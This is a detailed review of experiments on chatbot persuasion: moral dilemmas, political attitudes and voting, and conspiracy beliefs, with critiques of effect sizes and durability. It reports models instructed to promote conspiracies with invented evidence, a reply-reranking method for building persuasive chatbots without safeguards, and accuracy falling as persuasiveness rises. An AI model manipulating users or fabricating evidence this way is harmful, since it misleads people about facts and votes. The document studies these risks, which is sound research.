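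The table compares the values in the main text with values recalculated from the averages and test statistics.

| Comparison | Printed d, straight after | Printed d, two weeks later | Recalculated, straight after | Recalculated, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards strictness, 26 people | 1.58 | 2.27 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Towards leniency, same 26 people | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Towards leniency, all 47 people | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
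| Both directions, against neutral chatbot | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Most of the recalculated effects shrink, and the one increase is trivial. Average ratings moved slightly further between the conversation and the follow-up, but people's changes also became more varied, which would make a misprinted d look larger.

Even the recalculated effects may be too large, because they include any regression to the mean. Comparing the two chatbots, as in the last row of the table, doesn't remove it. Teng and colleagues counted a change as positive for the persuasive chatbot when it went in the intended direction, but for the neutral chatbot they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the persuasive chatbot's score but largely cancel out in the neutral chatbot's, because ratings of the acts paired with neutral chats started at about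 5.5 on average.

Their supplementary check, which compared persuaded ratings with neutral ones that had started on the same side of 5, doesn't show how much of the effect lasted. Over the two weeks after the conversations, the high neutral ratings fell and the low ones tended to rise, so both were moving closer to the persuaded ones. The check looked at the immediate change and the later change separately. Measuring a lasting effect would require comparing the whole change from first rating to follow-up with the change in neutral ratings that had started equally high or low.

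Discussion itself might also make people more moderate. Thinking about a wrongdoer's motives and victims for five minutes could raise considerations on both sides, whichever way the chatbot argued. The neutral chatbot never discussed the acts, so this effect can't be separated from persuasion. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot argued would solve both problems, because some people who rated an act 7 would then face arguments for rating it 9. Teng and colleagues did this only when the first rating was exactly 5. Lyu and colleagues' first study avoids these problems because it randomly assigned the principle each person heard, so it is the better evidence that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments can last two weeks.

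### Changed values or remembered arguments

Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting differences as evidence that participants had internalised the chatbots' principles. But both experiments asked about the same cases at the follow-up, so there are simpler explanations. A participant might remember deciding that the driver should swerve and want to stay consistent, or she might have forgotten her answer but remember an argument about the driver. She might also have changed her belief about what would happen in the scenario. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reject a harmful act because they doubt it would work, and process dissociation counts that as following a rule. If a chatbot convinced her that swerving would save the mother and child, her outcome-based score would rise without a change in her values.

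People may forget some details in two weeks, but they probably remember a dilemma they have discussed and settled. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) guarded against this more carefully. They asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and changed the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to recognise the cases.

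Although nobody tried to persuade Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants, 49% of their ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. These changes cannot explain why Lyu and colleagues' two randomly assigned groups moved apart, and they seem too small to explain all the reversals that followed a single counterargument from ChatGPT. In the footbridge dilemma, 10% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants switched sides, compared with 37% of Tamura and colleagues', though the samples and scales differed.

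The wavering raises doubts about whether people held firm values for a chatbot to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if stable values guide moral judgments, people should at least judge the same case the same way twice. Some participants in the chatbot experiments may have had no settled view of a dilemma until they discussed it with the chatbot. Tamura and colleagues' results fit this, since people who were less confident in their first judgment, or found it harder to make, were more likely to change it.

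To help separate these explanations, researchers could have people discuss ten dilemmas and, two weeks later, ask them about those ten and ten new ones. If the groups differed only on the old dilemmas, memory or consistency would be the likely reason. If they also differed on new dilemmas that closely resembled the old ones, people would probably have learned an argument they could reuse. A difference on unrelated dilemmas, such as one about flood defences when the chatbot had discussed only cars and hospitals, would be the best evidence that people were applying a different principle.

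The policy questions in Lyu and colleagues' second study come closest to such a test, because the conversation hadn't covered those policies. But participants answered them in the same session, when the chatbot's arguments were still fresh, and the evidence of an effect was indirect. The inconsistent punishment ratings in Hong Kong suggest that influence may not spread far. Teng and colleagues respond that their chatbot targeted only ratings of immorality, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate judgment. Both points are reasonable, but a deep change in values should affect some judgments that the chatbot didn't target.

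Researchers could use choices about real money to test whether a new principle still guides people when applying it has consequences. For example, they could promise a stranger £10 and let participants cancel the payment so that five other people receive £10 each. Participants who had really become more inclined to judge by outcomes should be more willing to cancel it, while those with a stronger rule against harm should be less willing. In another version, participants would have to give up part of their own fee to help the five. If they still chose differently two weeks later with their own money at stake, that would be much harder to explain as merely remembering what they had said to a chatbot than a changed answer about a hypothetical runaway trolley.

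## Conversations that change political attitudes and voting intentions

Experiments on political persuasion are much larger than those on moral dilemmas, and most compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. They measure attitudes towards policies and candidates.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 LLMs on 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across all versions of the chatbot was 9.4 points, rising to 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position.

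Talking with a model changed attitudes more than reading a message it wrote. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted attitudes by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained.

### What makes a model more persuasive

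The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the average effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
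| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive on average, but this was clear only among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, whose developers each use their own undisclosed methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

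The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. Fine-tuning models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference to their persuasiveness. The other method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With this method, a small open model was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. People with little money or computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's model or its safeguards.

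The instructions given to the models mattered about as much. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than this second instruction. They included moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening at length and inviting people to reflect on their own experience).

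No method of personalisation added more than a point. The researchers gave some models the person's first rating and their reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. They estimate that combining the best model, training, prompt and personalisation would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

### Elections and a ballot measure

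Voters usually know more about leading candidates than about an obscure policy, so their preferences between candidates should be harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before national elections in three countries. Each participant talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press summary (2025).

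Each figure in the table is the gap, after the conversations, between people who talked to opposing advocates, so it isn't directly comparable with an effect measured against a neutral control group. The figures for Canada and Poland come from the standard version of the chatbot.

| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
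| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The effect in the US was probably smaller because most participants already had firm views on Trump and Harris. Conversations about policy had roughly twice the effect of conversations about the candidates' character (about 3.8 points compared with 2.0). Chatbots that argued for the candidate a participant already supported also made that participant about 2 points more likely to say they would vote, mainly among those who weren't already certain to.

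A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the paper's manuscript title) noted in the published peer-review file that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The figures for intended votes partly address this, since they count only people who said they would choose differently, but nobody checked how participants actually voted.

The effects were larger on a less familiar question. Lin and colleagues surveyed roughly 500 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among the 193 without extreme views, support was 22.7 points higher after a chatbot argued for the measure than after one argued against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it.

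The researchers recontacted the American election participants more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. They based this on whether people whose answers changed more during the conversation were also further from their first answers at the follow-up. But regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A woman whose real preference is 30 but who first marks 40 by mistake will probably mark about 30 on both later occasions, which looks like lasting persuasion. Adjusting for first answers, as Lin and colleagues do, doesn't fully solve this problem.

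Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. At the follow-up, the gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size and no longer statistically significant, though the sample may have been too small to detect an effect that size. The gap in intended votes for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, while the gap for Trump had disappeared.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

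Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The first experiment compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Some people talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video.

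The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5 points.

The first experiment also had chatbots argue against a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault left the advertisement blank. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate for the advertisement from their own earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. The adjusted estimate was 0.059, compared with 0.136 for the chatbots. The earlier study had found no significant difference between advertisements and an older model, Claude 3.5.

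Anthropic's Claude models had the largest average effect in both experiments. xAI's Grok 4 was generally the weakest, although on immigration it was almost level with GPT-4.1. In the second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, and all of them had larger effects when arguing for the liberal position. This gap could be due to the models, the two issues, or differences between the participants who started on each side.

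The comparison with advertisements doesn't show that AI argues better than people. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, far more than anyone can say in a minute, and it could answer objections. Campaigns can also show advertisements to people who wouldn't agree to a long political chat.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Giving people and AI the same task is a fairer test of skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten British policies, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

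| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

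The AI's average effect was about 13 points. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves. The debaters, tournament performers and canvassers all competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. These debaters wrote longer messages afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

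The AI lost this lead when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With these limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

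The chat rules may have slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while their partner was writing. They also didn't know their partners and couldn't use voice or facial expression, which canvassers normally rely on. The results therefore apply to text chat between strangers, and a friend or a canvasser at the door might do better.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extended to charitable donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving away real money, but a difference of about 15 pence is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone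 to set up a monthly payment. When the researchers gave participants another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

### How a large amount of information might persuade

The leading explanation for the AI's advantage is that it can quickly produce many claims that respond to what the person has just said. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he opposes new homes in his village because the doctor's surgery is already full. Almost immediately, the chatbot replies with 300 words on how developers help pay for clinics, what happened in a similar village, and why a growing population might attract another doctor. A person typing for a minute and a half might make only one of these points. If the man then mentions traffic, the next reply addresses that. After six exchanges he has read dozens of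 claims in favour of the homes, many of them new to him, and has had little time to question any of them.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter, but their data cannot separate them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

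Slowing and shortening the AI's replies cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted persuasion well in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

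Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots not to use them. This reduced the gap in candidate preference from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Human persuaders may have another strength that makes up for making fewer claims, or extra claims may add less when people have to wait for them. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

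Researchers also disagree about whether instructing a chatbot to provide more information makes it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the large British study and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.174 to 0.203 but reduced that of GPT-5 from 0.204 to 0.110. When they had an AI rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations, the use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people were persuaded. Urging people to act, for instance by contacting a representative, was most strongly linked to persuasion. But a chatbot may suggest action mostly to people who have already started to agree, so the link may not mean that the tactic works.

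The experiments may disagree partly because Lin and colleagues banned facts, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for more of them from recent models that may already have been using plenty. Chen and colleagues also point out that banning facts could make a chatbot worse in other ways. Neither point explains why GPT-5 became so much less persuasive, and with only two issues the result may not hold for politics in general. There is fairly good evidence that facts make a chatbot more persuasive, but not that adding more facts always does.

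There is less support for the idea that claims persuade because they are tailored to the individual. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages on controversial American issues with messages customised to the reader and with interactive exchanges designed to make people think harder about the issue. Neither customisation nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. In Poland, Lin and colleagues' chatbot was 1.6 points less persuasive when it didn't personalise its arguments, but the difference was not significant.

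The British study found a clear advantage for conversation, and its much larger sample makes that finding hard to dismiss. But it compared a full conversation with a single 200-word message. People who had the conversation probably read more arguments, so the amount of material may have persuaded them rather than the exchange itself. A static text with as many claims as the conversation would be a better comparison. The small gains from giving a chatbot personal details don't show whether the exchange matters either, because a chatbot that doesn't know someone's age or party can still answer the objection they have just typed.

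### More persuasive and less accurate

The British study used an AI with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims made in the conversations, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate, but claims tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. In the settings that combined the most persuasive features, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

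The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion after the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. This suggests that developers could reduce false claims without losing much persuasiveness.

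Readers are unlikely to notice the errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants were barely more likely to think a partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate were less accurate in all three countries, according to Nature Asia. In the American election experiment, the chatbot supporting Trump was less accurate than the one supporting Harris by roughly 35 points on a 100-point scale in the first message, and by less than 10 by the fourth. Twelve other models showed a similar gap when Lin and colleagues had them write opening replies.

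Some of these scores are hard to interpret because the automated checker also scored matters of opinion. It gave 0 out of 100 both to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity. One referee had asked whether such praise was a factual claim. Political bias in the checker is less likely to explain the gap, since a balanced group of 801 Democrats and Republicans agreed on average with its verdicts on all 80 statements they reviewed.

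### New facts or new priorities

The main results of these studies don't show whether people changed their beliefs or their priorities, since either could produce the same survey answer.

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that chatbots change people's beliefs rather than their values. Chatbots were considerably less persuasive when they were barred from using facts, and instructing them to appeal to the listener's values worked less well than a basic instruction to persuade. Even the donation experiment, which asked people to give a charity money they could have kept, relied on facts. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, so participants may have come to think their money would do more good without caring any more about children.

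The results on the ballot measure offer some evidence of a broader change. Among people without extreme views, support for legalising drugs in general also differed by 8.9 points depending on which side the chatbot argued for, and support for legalising synthetic drugs differed by 5.3 points. There was no significant effect on views about cannabis. If the chatbot had changed how much people valued personal freedom, their views on cannabis should have changed too, unless those views were already settled. Participants may instead have learned something about the risks of drugs that they applied to the less familiar ones.

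If chatbots persuade people mainly through factual claims, many of these people still want what they wanted before, like the mother who came to favour the cycle lane. Their change of mind is an improvement only if the new beliefs are true. A voter who backs a policy because of a figure the chatbot got wrong may be pleased when it passes, but only until she learns of the mistake.

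## How long beliefs and attitudes stay changed after a conversation

A month after British participants discussed politics with GPT-4o, less than half of the effect on their attitudes remained. Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reported that a conversation of about eight minutes reduced Americans' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction was still there two months later.

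### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

Participants named a theory they found credible and wrote down the evidence that had convinced them. The researchers gave this evidence and the person's confidence rating to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to talk the person out of the belief. The chatbot could therefore begin by answering that person's own reasons. If someone believed the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks, and their reason was that burning jet fuel can't melt steel, the chatbot might reply that steel weakens well below its melting point. Someone who held the same theory because of how a third building fell would get a different reply. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts at correction had failed because they argued against a theory in general and didn't address the evidence that individual believers cared about.

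The conversation had three rounds. A comparison group of 40% of participants talked with the chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters. In the first experiment, confidence fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. Just over 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. A second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. In the first two experiments combined, the effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

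Only the first experiment followed up with participants, after 10 days and again after two months. At both points, average confidence had not detectably changed from its level right after the conversation, and the two-month estimate had a margin of error of about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, roughly three-quarters of its original size.

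The debunking conversations also affected beliefs that participants had not discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Their confidence in the ones they had initially believed fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the comparison group. Regression to the mean probably explains the comparison group's fall, since the analysis covered only theories that participants had initially rated high. The difference between the groups was about 6 points, and it was still 5.3 points two months later.

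This spillover is better evidence of a general change than the results of the two-week studies of moral judgment, where participants judged the same cases again. Someone who only remembered a fact about jet fuel would have no reason to doubt a theory about the moon landing. However, the follow-up repeated the same questions, so a wish to stay consistent may have influenced participants' answers.

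### The errors in the published data

In June 2026 *Science* gave the article an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem while a journal looks into it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described. An error in the code for merging files had also added extra rows to the public dataset. These problems made it hard for others to reproduce some of the article's numbers. The researchers sent *Science* a new analysis that started from the raw data, and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

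In September 2026, the researchers added tables of corrected data to the study's public archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The original article counted 2,190 believers. The corrected screening leaves 2,094, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation and are included in the main analyses. The archive's summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The correction came from the researchers, not the journal. The more detailed effects described above are from the 2024 article, so some of them will probably change slightly.

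The immediate effect doesn't depend on the faulty dataset. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Just the Facts* found a similar effect in a new sample. The two-month result has less support, because it comes from one sample of roughly 750 people, only some of whom discussed their theory.

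### What produced the drop

A chatbot might reduce belief in a conspiracy theory for reasons that have little to do with the evidence it presents. People might defer to a machine they consider neutral, feel less defensive with a friendly partner, or give in to a stream of long replies. To separate these explanations in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 believers to a standard version of the conversation or one of seven others that each changed a single feature.

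The effect remained when the researchers announced the chatbot's aim beforehand, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them. It also remained when replies were about half the usual length. The only change that substantially reduced the effect was telling the model to persuade without evidence or arguments. That version still told people their theory was false, so contradiction by an AI did not produce the full effect on its own. Costello and colleagues reported no effect in this group in an earlier version of the paper.

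Two of the versions tested whether the drop came from how the researchers measured belief. Participants normally explained their evidence before giving their first rating, and explaining a belief can itself expose gaps in it. Asking for the rating first made no substantial difference. The statement they rated also often included their evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they gave up one detail. For example, someone who rated "the moon landing was staged because the flag waves" might stop believing that the flag was evidence but still believe the landing was staged. The effect also held when the statement left such evidence out.

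Facts and arguments therefore caused most of the drop in belief, although tone or trust may have contributed too little for the experiment to detect. The experiment compared the groups only immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether facts and arguments also explain why belief stayed down.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single tailored message produced the effect. Believers had already written out their evidence for the conspiracy, and the message responded to it, as a reply in a conversation would. This may explain the apparent conflict with the British political study, in which conversations were more persuasive than messages. Readers of a political message may have objections that it doesn't address.

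Participants also said that facts had persuaded them. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people are poor at identifying what changed their answers, and the researchers asked what had been persuasive only if a person's rating had fallen. Who delivers the message seems to matter little here too. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations still work when people think they are talking to a human.

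Questions, as well as facts, can weaken a conspiracy belief. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they held it with less conviction afterwards. Such questions may work by leading people to notice missing evidence for themselves.

### Theories tied to prejudice, party and breaking news

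*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* tested whether AI could change conspiracy beliefs that ought to be harder to shift because they support a prejudice or a political identity. The study included 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory with some of them, and the rest were in one of two comparison groups. The conversations substantially reduced belief in the theory. They also somewhat improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with an unfavourable view, so correcting a factual belief appears to have changed an attitude as well.

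In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The chatbot tailored its information to each person's claim, and in one of two versions it also appealed to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Since both checked the person's claims against the facts, this fits the finding that such conversations change beliefs mainly through evidence.

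A chatbot has much less evidence to offer when an event has only just happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who held conspiratorial views of recent events. The first took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people analyzed), and the second about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Compared with an unrelated conversation, a debunking conversation with a chatbot lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did.

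These effects are about half the size of those for older theories, but they are surprisingly large given how little anyone knew about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the chatbot relied less on facts and logic than it did with older theories. It more often advised caution while information was scarce, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. Nobody randomly varied these tactics, so it isn't clear which helped. The conversations did not raise trust in the official account of the shooting, perhaps because hardly any official account existed.

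Models can also make mistakes when discussing recent news. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the chatbot wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. Only seven of these people were among the believers in the main analysis, and leaving them out made little difference to the results.

The follow-up questions were about new events, so they measure spillover rather than how long the original change lasted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second would-be assassin. Among the 270 believers who returned, those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt.

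The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a month after the conversations, found no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a recent attack on a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

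Costello and colleagues also estimate that 12% of each person's immediate change carried over to beliefs about the church attack, and 19% to other theories. They used the same method as the American election study. Regression to the mean can distort estimates made this way, and Costello and colleagues treat theirs as only suggestive. The percentages did not differ significantly between people who had discussed Kirk's death with the chatbot and people in the comparison groups, so they may not reflect the chatbot's influence at all.

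All of these participants were paid to finish a survey. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, studied visitors to the researchers' public debunking website, many of them probably drawn by news coverage. Most visitors left without completing a conversation. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The study had no comparison group, and more than two-thirds of those who reported a party preference leaned Democratic, so the figures are weak evidence of how committed believers would respond.

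### Using the same method to spread conspiracy theories

If people respond to what look like facts, a chatbot should be able to talk them into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. Another AI model fact-checked the theories and rated about nine in ten of them false.

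The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The researchers allowed every model to invent evidence, except the version of GPT-4o they told to be accurate.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
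| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, true arguments were not consistently more persuasive than false ones, but they more often produced the largest changes. With the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False arguments more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it.

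In the first two experiments, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's and said it gave them more new information. With the unguarded model, trust in AI also rose slightly more after the misleading conversations than after the debunking ones. Users' approval of a chatbot is evidently a poor guide to whether it told the truth.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely affected its ability to debunk them. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began presenting real evidence. When it did argue for a theory, it was still nearly two-thirds as persuasive as usual. A chatbot can mislead with true statements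 by selecting suggestive ones and omitting context. For instance, it could accurately list several government cover-ups to make an unrelated alleged one seem likely, without mentioning that investigators had found no evidence of it.

When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of cases and refused in another 15.6%, even though it hadn't been told to be accurate. Belief fell by 14 points on average. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, although the other three models in the experiment usually complied.

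The rise in belief was easy to reverse, at least straight away. After the final ratings, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour went from 49% confidence to 99% after talking with standard GPT-4o, then to 10% after the correction.

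This reversal shows that a new false belief can be easy to undo when a rebuttal arrives within minutes. It doesn't show what would happen if someone held the belief for two months, told friends about it and was never corrected, and it would be unethical to deliberately leave participants misinformed for that long to find out. The reversal also makes the evidence for lasting debunking harder to interpret. If people tend to believe whatever the latest persuasive conversation argued for, the debunking in the *Science* study may have lasted partly because no equally well-prepared chatbot argued the other side afterwards.

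Beliefs and public statements changed differently. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion willing to share a supportive post by 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting a theory increased it by at most 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation is at stake, so someone can become more inclined to believe a theory without becoming willing to defend it in public.

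### Why a lasting change need not be an improvement

Costello and colleagues argue in the *Science* study that the lasting effect suggests participants seriously considered the arguments. Psychologists have long associated careful thought with more durable attitude change than superficial cues produce. Even if that is right, people can think carefully about bad evidence. Suppose two sisters are unsure whether the moon landing was staged. One talks with a chatbot that presents the historical record, and the other with a chatbot that invents a confession by a film director. If both are convinced, a survey two months later could find that both still hold their new views, although only the first sister is better informed.

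A better test would check whether the new belief is true, whether the chatbot's evidence was accurate, and whether the belief survives a good opposing argument. The *Science* study offers some evidence of accuracy. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In 1.2% of cases, the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not significantly reduce belief in these, even though it had the same instructions to persuade. With so few cases, the estimate could not rule out a large effect in either direction, but it did differ significantly from the effect on the other theories.

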